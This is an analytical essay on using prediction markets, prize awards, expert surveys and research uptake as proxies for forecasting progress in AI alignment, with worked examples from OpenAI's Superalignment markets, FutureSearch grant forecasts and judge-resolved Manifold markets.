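| 35% | 5% | 87% | 82% |
| 60% | 10% | 42% | 24% |
| 90% | 30% | 2% | 0.2% |

Two forecasters could have published the same 31% and received the same Brier score while disagreeing about progress. One who thought ARC was very hard to please could have been almost certain of major progress, both before and after the result, while one who thought ARC was easily impressed could have expected none. Anyone who uses a proxy to forecast progress should therefore publish $a$ and $b$ too, so that readers can dispute those values and work out how the result should change an estimate of progress.

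### OpenAI's four-year goal

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023) set the goal of solving "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years", where superintelligence means AI much smarter than humans. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike would lead a new team, and OpenAI would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to the problem. The team planned to build an AI about as good at alignment research as a human and have it do much of the remaining work. They would also deliberately train misaligned models to test whether their methods could detect the misalignment. According to a footnote, solving the problem includes convincing the machine learning and safety community that it has been solved.

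The same day, NMorrison (2023) turned the goal into a Metaculus question, *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges*, with a deadline of 30 June 2027. The forecast was 1% in September 2025, from 215 forecasters, and still 1% in June 2026, from 218.

This 1% is a forecast of what OpenAI will announce, so it is compatible with a great deal of progress. A university group might find a method that convinces everybody, leaving OpenAI with nothing of its own to announce. OpenAI could even succeed on schedule but too late to count, because the question closes five days before the company's four years end on 5 July. The question could also resolve positively without progress, if OpenAI made an announcement in June 2027 that few outside researchers believed. A question writer could guard against this by requiring, as OpenAI's footnote does, that the community be convinced,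 but then somebody would have to find out what the community thinks.

A question settled by an announcement needs careful rules. Manifold's *Will OpenAI publicly state that they know how to safely align* asks about a superintelligence before 2030. To resolve yes, OpenAI must claim with at least 95% confidence that its current techniques would work. An interview with a senior leader is enough unless another senior leader disagrees. Twelve traders had put this at 21%. The opposite question, Manifold's *Will OpenAI publicly state that they DON'T know how to safely align*, covers statements after 2027, and its 24 traders had reached 23%. Both questions resolve no if OpenAI makes no statement or its leaders disagree. Together, the prices imply at least a 56% chance that neither question resolves yes.

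The 23% looks too low. OpenAI has already written that aligning superintelligent systems robustly "requires more technical work". Its chief scientist wrote in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, September 2026) that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. If he says something similar about superintelligence in 2028 and no colleague objects, the mirror question resolves yes.

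### The market that closed when the team did

The Manifold market *Will OpenAI's Superalignment project produce a significant breakthrough in alignment research* set a deadline of the end of 2026. To resolve yes, it required a breakthrough about as significant for alignment as the Transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, was for deep learning. The market's creator admitted that this standard was subjective and promised not to bet. The market would resolve no if the team dissolved or significantly reorganised before announcing such a breakthrough.

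In May 2024 Sutskever left OpenAI, and Leike resigned a few days later. Fortune (2024) reported that the company then told the remaining 25 or so people that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Fortune also reported that OpenAI had never met its pledge on computing power. According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), however, the company said that it had begun weeks earlier to integrate the team's work more deeply with its other research. The Manifold market, which had attracted 163 traders, resolved no on 17 May, more than two and a half years early.

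That was the right resolution under the rules. The clause was reasonable for a question about one project, since a disbanded team can't produce anything, and closing early freed the traders' money. But the early closure measured a change in how OpenAI organised its teams. Although the loss of both leaders and the missing computing power did make a breakthrough at OpenAI less likely, the market would have closed the same way if OpenAI had merged the team into a larger and better funded one.

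From the start, the price combined two forecasts, one of the breakthrough and one of the team's survival. Suppose one trader gave OpenAI a 20% chance of a breakthrough by 2027, and the team a 50% chance of lasting long enough to announce it. Another trader gave the breakthrough 10% and never considered that the team might dissolve. Both would have thought 10% a fair price, and both would have received a Brier score of 0.01 if the question resolved No.

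The market settled as no in 2024, but progress was still possible afterwards. One of the reassigned researchers, for example, could have made the breakthrough at OpenAI in 2025. The progress reported since is more modest. Pachocki reports "meaningful progress" on alignment, and says that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than an earlier model, thanks to methods OpenAI had been working on for a long time. He also says that OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of how models generalise from their training, and is unlikely to develop one soon without the help of more powerful AI. By this account, OpenAI has made practical progress but the theoretical problem is still open. The market's result is not evidence about either.

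The market could also have resolved yes without much progress on aligning a superintelligence. Under one of its creator's examples, the team would have made a sufficient breakthrough if, in 2024, it had found the circuit that GPT-3 uses for addition, explained how training produces it, and edited it to introduce a chosen error, such as carrying a digit two places instead of one. A trader on Manifold objected that this would be impressive work but not a breakthrough in solving alignment.

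A similar clause ended another market three days later. Manifold's *Will Superalignment succeed, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky?* would resolve no if the team dissolved, reorganised or moved to an unpromising direction before Yudkowsky thought it had succeeded. Its creator had explained that the clause was meant to cover a pivot away from working directly on alignment. OpenAI said that other teams would continue the work, so a trader could have argued that this had not happened. The creator still closed the market after Yudkowsky reposted the news.

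Splitting the question would have avoided this in both markets. One market could be on whether the team will still exist at the end of 2026, and another on whether OpenAI, or anyone who had been on the team, will have announced a breakthrough by then. Voiding the market when the team dissolves would bias the results, because a company is more likely to dissolve a team that is failing.

### The share of experts who are satisfied

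Metaculus' *What percentage of AI alignment experts surveyed in 2029 will consider alignment* (2025) asks how many will think the techniques of the day sufficient. The question opened on 23 January 2025 and should resolve in January 2030. Forecasters give a whole distribution over the possible percentages, and the community's median has moved a good deal:

| Forecast | Forecasters | Median |
|---|---|---|
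| Metaculus, January 2025 | 14 | 23.6% |
| Metaculus, March 2025 | 25 | 29.8% |
| Metaculus, July 2025 | 33 | 30.6% |
| Metaculus, September 2025 | 35 | 40.6% |
| Metaculus, June 2026 | 37 | 19.8% |

The median of 30.6% is a forecast of the share of experts who will be satisfied, not a 31% chance that researchers will have solved alignment by 2029. In July 2025 the distribution's upper quartile was 51.5%, so the forecasters saw roughly a one-in-four chance that a majority of the experts would be satisfied. A judge can give that probability a Brier score, and can score the whole distribution by doing the same for every possible threshold and averaging the results.

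The median rose by ten points between July and September 2025, while the number of forecasters rose by two. By the following June, the median had halved. With so few forecasters, it is hard to know whether such moves reflect news about alignment or a few people changing their minds.

The survey's result will depend heavily on whom the surveyors ask and who replies. Suppose half of the alignment researchers at AI companies are satisfied, but only a tenth of those elsewhere are. If 40 company researchers and 10 others reply, the result is 42%. If 10 company researchers and 40 others reply, it is 18%. This 24-point gap comes entirely from who replied, and it is slightly wider than the range the median has covered since the question opened. There is also random error. With 50 replies and a true share of 30%, the standard error is 6.5 percentage points.

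Even a perfect sample would measure whether techniques are keeping up with AI, which is different from whether they are improving. Imagine that by 2029 researchers have solved ELK, but AI systems have become so capable that ELK looks like a small part of the problem. The share of satisfied experts falls in spite of the progress. Or imagine that AI capabilities stop improving in 2027. The existing techniques may turn out to be good enough for the existing models, so the share rises although nobody has had a new idea. A question writer can separate the two by asking the same people a second question, as in this example with invented numbers:

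In October 2029 a named survey organisation will write to 300 people, drawn at random from everyone who published a paper on AI alignment at any of five named conferences in 2027 or 2028. It will ask (1) whether the alignment techniques available today are sufficient for the most capable AI that developers could build today, and (2) whether anyone has solved, since 1 January 2027, a theoretical problem in alignment that the respondent then considered important. The forecasts are for the percentage of people who answer yes to each question, with "don't know" counted as no. If the results are not public by 31 January 2030, or if fewer than 100 people reply, three named judges will each interview 20 people drawn at random from the same list and use their answers instead. For (1) the median forecast is 20%, with quartiles of 10% and 35%. For (2) it is 45%, with quartiles of 25% and 65%.

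The fallback is needed because surveys often come out late or not at all. Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* was to resolve on the median answer in the next Expert Survey on Progress in AI, a recurring poll of AI researchers. The results of the 2024 survey stayed unpublished, and the market's deadline was extended instead of the question being resolved. If a five-year question has no fallback and the surveyors lose their funding, its forecasts can't be scored.

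### When a proxy is good enough

Proxy questions are useful because they can be resolved clearly and with little effort. ARC published a list of awards, so questions about them could be resolved without arguing about what a model really knows. A panel deciding whether the contest had produced major progress would have had to read 197 proposals, and its members might well have disagreed. The reduced effort matters most to anyone who needs hundreds of questions to compare forecasters. However, scores on these questions mainly measure skill at predicting prizes and announcements.

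Some readers need a forecaster who is good at predicting the event itself, rather than the progress it stands for. Someone deciding whether to spend January on an ELK proposal needed to know the chance of winning a prize. Someone with a job offer from the Superalignment team in 2023 would have wanted to know how likely the team was to dissolve.

A proxy for progress works best when the problem is precise. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered a prize for two problems about filling in the missing entries of a matrix, which is a table of numbers. Anyone competent could check a claimed solution, so ARC was very unlikely to award the prize for a wrong solution or withhold it from a correct one that was entered. *Matrix completion prize results* reports no complete solutions and three partial awards of $500. ARC concluded that the problems are hard and that it was probably not overlooking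 a simple solution. It also guessed that part of what it had asked for was impossible. ARC learned more about the problem from this negative result than from the one in the ELK contest, at a small fraction of the price.

For problems stated only in words, the choice is between a proxy that measures the wrong thing and a panel that makes mistakes. Suppose a panel is right 80% of the time, whether or not there has been progress. A yes from the panel multiplies the odds of progress by $0.8/0.2=4$, and a no divides them by 4. In the middle row of the earlier table, ARC awards the prize 60% of the time if there is progress and 10% if there isn't. A prize multiplies the odds by $0.6/0.1=6$, but the lack of one only divides them by $0.9/0.4=2.25$. In this example, the proxy is more informative than the panel if the answer is yes and less informative if it is no. Hard problems usually stay unsolved,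 so most questions about them will resolve no, which favours the panel.

A question writer can combine proxies with panel review by settling every question with its proxy and asking a panel to review a random tenth. The review would show how often the proxies wrongly give a yes or a no, which nobody has measured for alignment. Question writers can also ask forecasters how much the proxy event matters. Metaculus, for example, let people forecast human extinction by 2100 with and without OpenAI's announcement. A forecaster who gives the same figure in both cases thinks the announcement carries no information about the danger. But the announcement has only a 1% chance of coming, so almost certainly no one will ever score the forecasts that depend on it. A proxy with a chance nearer 50% would be a better condition.

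## Forecasts of whether funded research will be taken up

A forecaster can use uptake as a proxy for progress, alongside prizes, announcements and surveys. Uptake means that other people start to rely on the work. Uptake forecasts suit donors, who must choose between projects long before anyone knows which problems the projects will solve. In August 2026 FutureSearch, a company that sells AI-generated forecasts, published uptake forecasts for 18 AI safety projects that were seeking donations. None has resolved yet.

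For each project, FutureSearch's *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* asked whether a named outside actor would, by the end of 2028, take a publicly documented step that required substantial resources and relied on the project's new work. Only work produced after 1 August 2026 counts as new, and a passing citation does not count as a step. The AI forecaster gave each project three probabilities, one each for a donor giving nothing, part of the requested amount or all of it. The 54 forecasts cost $57 in total.

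Three of the projects are largely theoretical. Abram Demski studies when an AI that can modify itself would choose to keep properties such as its safety constraints, a problem known as "tiling agents". Thane Ruthenis wants to build a powerful, human-readable model of the world with no agent attached to act on it. Timaeus uses singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of learning, to study how structure forms in neural networks during training.

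| Project | Partial and full donation | Chance with nothing | With partial | With full | Full donation per percentage point gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demski | $50,000; $144,000 | 22% | 28% | 33% | $13,000 |
| Ruthenis | $50,000; $200,000 | 21% | 29% | 34% | $15,000 |
| Timaeus | $150,000; $589,000 | 46% | 47% | 49% | $196,000 |

### What has to happen for a yes

These percentages are not comparable, because FutureSearch wrote different criteria for each project. Demski's research must be adopted by at least two safety actors, while Ruthenis's needs only one. If adoptions came independently and at a constant rate, Demski's 22% chance of at least two would imply a 59% chance of at least one. On that assumption, the forecasts imply that Demski's work is far more likely than Ruthenis's to be adopted at least once, although their figures in the table are almost the same.

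In their published reasoning, the forecaster treats the strict criteria as the main obstacle for both. Ruthenis must first publish something substantial. A recognised outsider must then build on it in published work or explicitly cite it when funding something. A second funder, perhaps attracted by the first donation, could therefore settle the question before any researcher had used the work.

"Nothing" also means only that this particular donor gives nothing, since both researchers had other funding. Ruthenis had already raised about $52,000, and Demski had funding through 2026. The $144,000 is a year's budget that Demski drew up for 2025. *Understanding Trust*, his crowdfunding request on Manifund, set a goal of $100,000 because one donor had already arranged to give that much. He also gave a 75% chance that he would spend at least 60% of his time on tiling over the following year, so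 a donor can't be sure what work the money will fund.

The forecast for Timaeus is whether two unaffiliated safety actors will use or extend its methods. Funding raises this forecast by only three points because Timaeus has merged into Resolution, a new alignment non-profit. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports a grant 270 times as large as the donation, though $52 million of it depends on hiring and computing needs. The small gain is therefore weak evidence about whether singular learning theory is promising. A donor would still want to know how little the donation would change the forecast, since FutureSearch's search for open proposals had found a 2024 appeal from an organisation that was no longer short of money.

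### A donor who picks likely winners

The chance that a project succeeds given that somebody funds it is different from the chance that the funding makes it succeed. Suppose a donor looks at 100 proposals, half of them strong and half weak. Strong projects succeed 60% of the time without a grant and 65% with one. Weak projects succeed 10% of the time without a grant and 15% with one. The donor is a good judge and funds 40 strong projects and 10 weak ones. The success rates are then

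$$\text{funded: }\frac{40\times0.65+10\times0.15}{50}=55\%,\qquad \text{not funded: }\frac{10\times0.60+40\times0.10}{50}=20\%.$$

Someone who forecast 55% for funded projects and 20% for the others would be perfectly calibrated. But each grant raised a project's chances by only five percentage points, and the other 30 points of the gap came from the donor's choice of projects.

Real funders also pick applicants who are already likely to succeed. *A Meta-evaluation of Scientific Research Proposals* (2009) compared funded and rejected grant applicants. The funded applicants' papers had about 25% more citations than the rejected applicants' papers before the awards, and about 32% more after. Compared with only the best of the rejected applicants, the funded applicants tended to have fewer citations both before and after, though only half of these results were statistically significant.

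AI forecasters can make the same confusion worse, because they take into account what a condition would reveal. In FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, the model Claude Opus 5 gave a 62% chance of a billion-dollar AI disaster if the United States passed a legislative pause on training advanced AI, and 8% if it did not. The model's reasoning was that Congress would pass a pause so quickly only after a terrible shock, which would also make a disaster more likely, not that the pause itself would cause disasters.

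FutureSearch tries to prevent this by instructing its forecaster to imagine advising someone who is about to decide, and to treat each option as a separate hypothetical. The forecaster must also account for other people's reactions, since a public donation may attract other donors or lead them to give elsewhere. The company says this works when one person decides, supplies the context, decides soon and cannot easily reverse the decision, but admits that it has no general solution.

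The published forecasts only partly met those conditions. There was no particular donor, and FutureSearch's *Forecast a Decision* confirms that the run included no facts about one. The effect of "a donation of $50,000" depends on who gives it, because a well-known foundation might attract other funders while an anonymous donor would not.

### Only one of the three forecasts gets an outcome

If Demski receives $144,000, the result will be evidence about the 33% forecast for that amount. Nobody will see what would have happened with $50,000 or with nothing, so nobody can score the 11-point gain in probability that the donor paid for. If he receives another amount, such as $80,000, none of the three forecasts applies exactly.

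Scoring all 18 projects together is of limited help. Adding up the probabilities gives 5.9 expected successes if this donor funds none of the projects and 8.5 if the donor fully funds them all. Even if the outcomes are independent, the standard deviation is about 1.8, so luck could easily hide the difference. The outcomes probably aren't independent, since many depend on whether governments and AI companies will credit outsiders publicly.

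A funder who pays forecasters by their scores and follows their advice can also give them a reason to misreport their beliefs. Suppose a forecaster believes that project A has a 50% chance of success and project B has a 10% chance. The funder will back the project with the higher forecast and score only that forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the funder picks A and the expected Brier score is 0.25. If the forecaster reports 5% for A and 10% for B, the funder picks B and the expected score is 0.09. Lower Brier scores are better, so the forecaster expects a better score from misleading the funder into backing the project less likely to succeed.

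*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) explains that the known remedy is to choose partly at random, so that every option has some chance of being chosen. The funder then divides each score by the chance that its option had. This makes the forecaster's expected total the same as if both projects had gone ahead, so the forecaster gains nothing by steering the decision. The drawback is that the funder must sometimes back the project that looks worse. If the funder does so only rarely, the scores become erratic, because an option with a 5% chance has its score multiplied by 20.

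Wang and Pfeiffer propose avoiding the lottery by having forecasters predict a signal that the funder will see whatever it decides. For a research funder, this could be a confidential referee's opinion of each proposal. Every forecast would then have an outcome, but forecasters would be predicting referees' opinions rather than whether the research will be taken up.

*Forecasting the way I think about it* argues that nobody can score a forecast that tries to isolate the effect of one policy. This is right for a single grant, but a funder can test forecasts of many grants by assigning some of them at random. Dynomight, in *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022), suggests that a large funder run prediction markets on a hundred expensive trials, fund a random 5% of them, and use the prices to choose among the rest. In *Decision Selection Bias*, the economist Robin Hanson suggests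 randomly rejecting about 5% of the proposals one would otherwise accept, which is cheaper because no money goes to a proposal that the funder thinks is bad.

Even with random assignment, detecting a small effect takes many grants. A funder would need about 255 funded projects and 255 unfunded ones to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 22% to 33% in a two-sided test at the 5% level. At $144,000 each, the grants would cost $37 million. Detecting Timaeus's rise from 46% to 49% would take about 4,300 projects of each kind.

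Disagreements between forecasters are still quicker to test. FutureSearch asked Claude Code, an AI agent from Anthropic, to forecast three of the projects. For the GPAI Policy Lab, which works on ways to prove how an AI model was trained, Claude Code gave a 28% chance of uptake without a donation and FutureSearch gave 11%. If the donor doesn't fund the project, uptake would favour Claude Code's forecast by 2.5 to one, and no uptake would favour FutureSearch's by 1.2 to one.

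FutureSearch says it is confident in its forecasts because its forecaster has beaten off-the-shelf AI agents on thousands of other questions. This record is a reason to take the 22% seriously, but it is little evidence about the 11 points, because ordinary questions have only one observed outcome each. FutureSearch also has a commercial interest in presenting the tool as useful to donors.

### Open Philanthropy's record

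A funder can more easily score predictions about the grants it makes. Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, asked its staff for such predictions when they recommended a grant. By March 2022 they had made 2,850, on topics ranging from vaccine trials to cage-free hens. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reports that 1,345 of these had come due. Staff had scored 743 as true or false and marked 115 "not assessed", and the remaining 487 were overdue.

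The average Brier score was 0.217. Predicting 50% every time would have scored 0.25, and 51% of the scored predictions came true. The predictions were well calibrated except for those made with over 90% confidence, of which only slightly more than half came true. There were only eight of these, but bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because if each had a 90% chance of coming true, three or more would fail only about 4% of the time.

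The score was modest mostly because staff were poor at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not. Prieto puts this ability, called resolution, at 0.037 on a scale that runs up to 0.25. That leaves only about 0.004 of the Brier score attributable to poor calibration. Staff made most of the predictions in seconds or minutes, so more work might have helped. Predictions with distant deadlines did about as well as those with near ones, perhaps because staff avoided distant questions that looked hard.

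The staff usually scored their own predictions, because they were the ones in contact with the grantee. Some predictions were about Open Philanthropy itself, such as an 80% chance that it would want to renew a grant. Since staff logged predictions only after a grant had been approved, all the predictions were about projects that got money. These predictions resemble the 55% in the example of the donor who picks winners. Even perfect calibration would not have shown how much the grants achieved.

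GiveWell, which recommends grants in global health and poverty, later found a similar pattern. *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) covers 198 resolved forecasts out of 660. Events happened somewhat less often than predicted when staff thought them likely, and somewhat more often when staff thought them unlikely. GiveWell and its grantees were also often too optimistic about timelines. Such optimism would be a serious fault in forecasts about theory, where the main doubt is often how long the work will take.

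The advantage of FutureSearch's questions over these internal predictions is that a judge can search public records for uptake, whether or not the project got its grant, without relying on a grantee's report. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (2026) notes that studies of peer review usually have outcomes only for funded applications, so they cannot test whether reviewers were right to reject the others.

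### Does uptake measure theoretical progress?

Uptake is better evidence than praise, because people who build on a result risk their own time and so have a reason to check it. But theoretical work can be good for years before anyone uses it. Demski writes that such abstract research often takes decades to reach applications. *Slow reception and under-citedness in climate change research* reports that Charles David Keeling's seminal 1960 paper had remarkably few citations before the 2000s. FutureSearch's question allows only 29 months. AI may shorten the wait, and Ruthenis expects that AI mathematicians could save years of work once his agenda is fully formalized.

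The timing of recognition depends on more than merit. *Delayed Recognition* lists other suggested causes of delay, including poor communication, too little promotion and the author's low standing. A donation might therefore raise uptake by paying for conference trips, without changing the research. Even though the theory would be no further along, the donation would deserve its 11 points on FutureSearch's measure.

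Uptake also depends on which topics are popular. Ruthenis (2025) complains in *Research Agenda* that alignment funders increasingly focus on large language models, and he expects only one fund to support his work. If most researchers study language models, a minor result about them will find two users more easily than a major result about something else. A forecast of uptake can also count a mistake as progress, since researchers may use a popular method for several years before someone finds the flaw. And some real progress would leave no public trace. For example, if Demski proved that a whole class of tiling results was impossible, other researchers might drop their plans without saying so publicly.

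In a small field, few people may be both able to use a new result and independent of the researcher who produced it. Demski says he is the only person he knows of, apart from his students, who still works on tiling. Anyone able to use a new tiling result is therefore likely to be a former student or collaborator, whom a strict judge would exclude. The merger of Timaeus also reduces the number of potential outside users. Resolution's founders came from Timaeus and from the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, so people who might have counted as outside users are now colleagues. Hiring more people who admire Resolution's work would leave fewer outsiders to adopt its methods. Its grant also includes money for other groups' alignment research, and a judge would have to decide whether those groups still count as unaffiliated.

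Funders and forecasters are also connected. Open Philanthropy's *FutureSearch benchmark for language model forecasting* records a $606,600 grant to FutureSearch, and the same funder, under its new name, is Resolution's only backer so far. A judge with no ties to anyone involved would therefore be hard to find, though these connections don't show that the forecasts are biased.

Here is a question that deals with some of these problems, with invented probabilities:

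On 1 March 2027 the funder will hold a public draw among the 20 theoretical proposals that its reviewers ranked 11th to 30th. It will fund ten in full and give the other ten nothing. Before the draw, the forecaster posts two probabilities that each proposal's results will be taken up, one if it is funded and one if it is not. For proposal 7, these are 30% and 22%. A proposal's results count as taken up if, by 31 December 2031, an outsider has published a proof, definition or method that depends on a result the applicant first published after the draw. An outsider is anyone who, on the day of the draw, had never been the applicant's co-author, student, employer, employee or funder. A citation counts only if the outsider's argument would have a gap without the result, and a grant does not count as uptake. Three named judges will search the public record for uptake of all 20 proposals and say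 whether they consider each adopted result to be progress on the problem the applicant set out to solve.

Each proposal has an even chance of funding whatever the forecaster says, so the forecaster gains nothing by misstating either probability. Who counts as an outsider is fixed on the day of the draw, so if an applicant later hires an early user, that person's use still counts towards a yes. Twenty proposals are far too few to measure an eight-point effect, so several funders would have to use the same rules and pool their results.

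## Markets settled by one researcher's judgement

The three judges in that funder's draw would have to say whether each result was progress. On several Manifold markets, one person decides this alone. The alignment researcher John Wentworth asked for such markets in *How to make prediction markets useful for alignment work* (Wentworth, 2022). He complained that nearly every AI question on these sites was about when AI would gain some capability, which hardly affected his daily decisions. He wanted to know which research he would later wish he had followed or dropped. So he suggested that researchers write down questions, such as how they will rank a topic's importance three years from now, promise to answer them, and open a market on each answer.

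A Manifold user, tailcalled, volunteered in the comments. Wentworth proposed a ranking of programmes, or several narrower questions on each, such as how tractable it would look and how much later work would use it. But as far as tailcalled knew, Manifold couldn't handle rankings, and it allowed only five free markets. So each programme got a single question, whether tailcalled would think by 20 October 2026 that it had "achieved something important". *AI research program prediction markets* (tailcalled, 2022) announced four of these, and tailcalled later added a fifth.

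Two other researchers, Jacob Pfau and Leo Gao, opened markets with the same deadline. Pfau (2022) copied tailcalled's wording in *Will Jacob Pfau think that the Eliciting Latent Knowledge research program has*, a market about research on ELK, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. Gao's market, Manifold's *Will ELK still be a major problem by Oct 20, 2026*, is also about his own future opinion. A fourth judge, AdamK, opened Manifold's *Will ARC's Heuristic Arguments research substantially advance AI alignment before 2027?*, which is due on 1 January 2027. The June 2026 prices come from Accrue's *Manifold Creator*, a third-party listing of tailcalled's markets.

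| Subject | Judge | Traders | Price of yes | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural abstractions | tailcalled | 29 | 27% | September 2024 |
| Natural abstractions | tailcalled | 31 | 13% | June 2026 |
| Brain-like AGI (making AI that works like a brain safe) | tailcalled | 20 | 22% | June 2026 |
| Shard theory (how rewards in training form values) | tailcalled | 22 | 14% | June 2026 |
| Infrabayesianism (learning when no hypothesis fits the world exactly) | tailcalled | 22 | 10% | June 2026 |
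| Belief state geometry (how networks represent uncertainty) | tailcalled | 24 | 24% | June 2026 |
| ELK research | Pfau | 14 | 31% | October 2025 |
| ELK still a major problem | Gao | 30 | 74% | December 2025 |
| ARC's heuristic arguments | AdamK | 5 | 26% | September 2025 |

No judge with an October deadline appears to have published a verdict by early December 2026, so nobody can score these prices yet. None of these judges had named a deputy, which seems an oversight for a four-year promise.

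### "Something important" about natural abstractions

Natural abstractions research starts from the idea that many different minds that observe the same world will form the same concepts. For example, a person and a neural network might both form the concept of a tree, because knowing that something is a tree helps both predict a lot about it. If this is right, people could translate between their own concepts and an AI's. According to Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, researchers hope to use such a theory to inspect an AI for dangerous properties, or to find the part that works like a goal and replace it with the user's values. One way to test the idea is to train networks of different designs on different data and see whether they represent the same things. *The Plan* (Wentworth, 2025) still described the underlying question of how a network comes to represent patterns in the data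 as something to figure out.

tailcalled, in *Will tailcalled think that the Natural Abstractions alignment research program has achieved*, was not neutral at the start. The programme seemed to have got stuck, with no real news for about half a year. tailcalled had also come to think that researchers would have to change the structure of networks before they could extract any abstractions, which sits badly with calling them natural. It is useful to traders that the judge admitted this. They could guess that the bar would be high.

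The word "important" remained vague. A commenter on *AI research program prediction markets* suggested restricting it to importance for alignment, but tailcalled declined, arguing that a programme that produces something important for science in general is also more likely to help with alignment. The question could therefore resolve yes on a result about learning that does nothing for safety.

In the same discussion, tailcalled guessed that the four programmes would produce 2.2 findings in total over the four years, an estimate to be taken "with a huge grain of salt". If the findings are spread evenly over the programmes and the years, each programme has a 42% chance of at least one by the deadline. For a programme that has produced nothing, the chance falls to 25% by September 2024 and 5% by June 2026. The market prices for natural abstractions in those months were 27% and 13%. Most of the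 fall is therefore what one would expect as the deadline gets closer, and shouldn't be read as bad news about the research. The June price may have been higher than 5% because tailcalled could still decide that something already published was important.

### When the programme or the judge moves on

Traders spotted several possible problems with the questions. One asked what would happen if Wentworth's work led somewhere valuable but natural abstractions weren't the best approach to the problem. tailcalled answered that pointing to a good new direction would count as an achievement, but that an unrelated change of direction might not. To distinguish the two, tailcalled would probably ask the researcher whether the programme had supplied the insight behind the change. Researchers may not know, and they have an incentive to remember the years before the change as useful.

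All the judges with an October deadline planned to consult people with a stake in the answer. tailcalled named Wentworth as a possible adviser, and Pfau named Paul Christiano and Jacob Hilton, who have both worked on ARC's programme. Gao promised that if his evidence against ELK being crucial was weak, he would defer "extra-hard" to people who still thought it was. These are the best-informed people to ask, but those who lost faith in a programme and left also know a good deal about it, and none of the judges mentioned asking them.

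A problem can also be absorbed into another one. Under Gao's rules, ELK still counts as a major problem if researchers have folded it into a more general problem whose solution would solve most of ELK. It no longer counts if they have found a substantially simpler subproblem that is the real crux and have moved their efforts there. A commenter asked about mechanistic anomaly detection, which aims to flag a model's output when the model produced it for an unusual reason. Such a detector might flag a prediction that a diamond will be visible if the predictor made it because of a photo over the lens. The market would resolve no if this is a simpler part of ELK and yes if it is ELK approached from another angle, and Gao doesn't seem to have replied. By June 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) listed anomaly detection as an optional ingredient of its programme, so ARC at least had not made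 it the crux.

The judge may also stop caring. Another commenter asked Gao what he would do if ELK was still unsolved, nobody had shown it to be unnecessary, and he simply no longer thought it mattered. He would resolve no, though he would need a lot of evidence. Pfau's rules also give a no if solving ELK comes to seem much less important than it did in 2022. But a no means different things in the two markets, because Gao's yes is bad news and Pfau's is good news:

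| State of ELK in October 2026 | Pfau's market | Gao's market |
|---|---|---|
| Solved, and fairly easy to apply | Yes | No |
| Solved in theory, but too costly to use | Very likely yes | Yes |
| A useful result, hard part still open | Pfau decides | Yes |
| Unsolved, but no longer seems to matter | No | No |
| Unsolved, and no progress | No | Yes |

Gao's price of 74% leaves a 26% chance that the market resolves no, but all of that could be the chance that ELK stops mattering rather than the chance of a solution. Pfau's price of 31% does not determine the chance of a solution either. A practical solution would resolve Pfau's market yes and Gao's no, and the two prices are compatible with any chance of that combination from zero to 26%. They do imply at least a 5% chance that both markets resolve yes, with something important achieved and ELK still a major problem.

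### AdamK's list of outcomes

AdamK also had a vague phrase to deal with, "substantially advanced", and dealt with it by listing examples. ARC's heuristic arguments are arguments that make a conclusion plausible without proving it, and ARC hoped to formalize them mainly in order to solve ELK. Any of five outcomes would resolve AdamK's market as yes:

- Heuristic arguments lead to a broadly applicable, scalable technique for ELK or for anomaly detection.
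- They lead to a method of verifying machine learning models that is the best available in some important respect.
- Someone successfully formalizes them, and a large AI lab says publicly that the theory is central to part of its research.
- The programme fails on its own terms, but work that it directly inspired produces such an advance.
- Paul Christiano publicly says something to the effect that the research substantially advanced alignment.

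The market resolves no if the mathematics succeeds but people don't consider it directly applicable or central to alignment. It also resolves no if the research produces only an anomaly detector that works in toy settings but can't find backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour) in the language model Llama 2. The advance must be publicly clear on 1 January 2027, so later recognition doesn't count.

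This list of outcomes is much better than "something important". The fourth outcome covers changes of direction in advance, which tailcalled had to clarify in the comments. The fifth is a mistake, because one generous sentence from ARC's own founder would settle the market.

 

The list also leaves room for dispute in January. ARC's work on estimating a network's average output grew out of heuristic arguments, and on wide random networks its method beats sampling with the same amount of compute. One trader could call that the best available verification method "in some important respect", and another could reply that random networks are a toy setting. The second argument looks stronger, because nobody deploys a random network, but AdamK will have to decide. His market on OpenAI's Superalignment team left similar room for judgement, because its examples of a breakthrough ended with anything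 else he would recognise on an "I know it when I see it" basis.

Better rules did not attract more traders. As of September 2025, five people had bet a total of 51 mana, Manifold's play money. *A Manifold market leaked the AI extinction statement* values 300 mana at $3, so the bets behind the 26% were worth about 50 cents. Gao's market had a volume of 1,117 mana, or about $11. Its price, volume and number of traders were the same in December 2025 as in July, so apparently nobody had traded for five months.

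### How a judge's mistakes move the price

Traders are paid according to the verdict, so they have to forecast the judge's mistakes as well as the research. Let $q$ be the chance that a programme really achieves something important, and suppose that the judge gives the wrong verdict with probability $e$ in either direction. The right price is

$$p = q(1-e)+(1-q)e = e+q(1-2e).$$

With a true chance of 5% and a 10% chance of error, the price is $0.045+0.095=14\%$. More than two-thirds of that price comes from the chance of a mistaken yes. If the judge says yes, the chance that the achievement is real is $0.045/0.14=32\%$.

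The judge's errors pull every price towards 50%. If the judge is wrong 10% of the time, Gao's 74% corresponds to a true chance of 80%, the 13% for natural abstractions to about 4%, and the 10% for infrabayesianism to zero. So traders who thought infrabayesianism had some chance must have expected tailcalled to be wrong less than 10% of the time, if they thought about it in these terms.

For long shots, a judge who mistakenly resolves yes out of generosity to friends distorts prices far more than one who misses a success by overlooking a good paper. When the true chance is 5%, raising the rate of mistaken yeses by one percentage point raises the right price by 0.95 points, while raising the rate of missed successes by one point lowers it by only 0.05.

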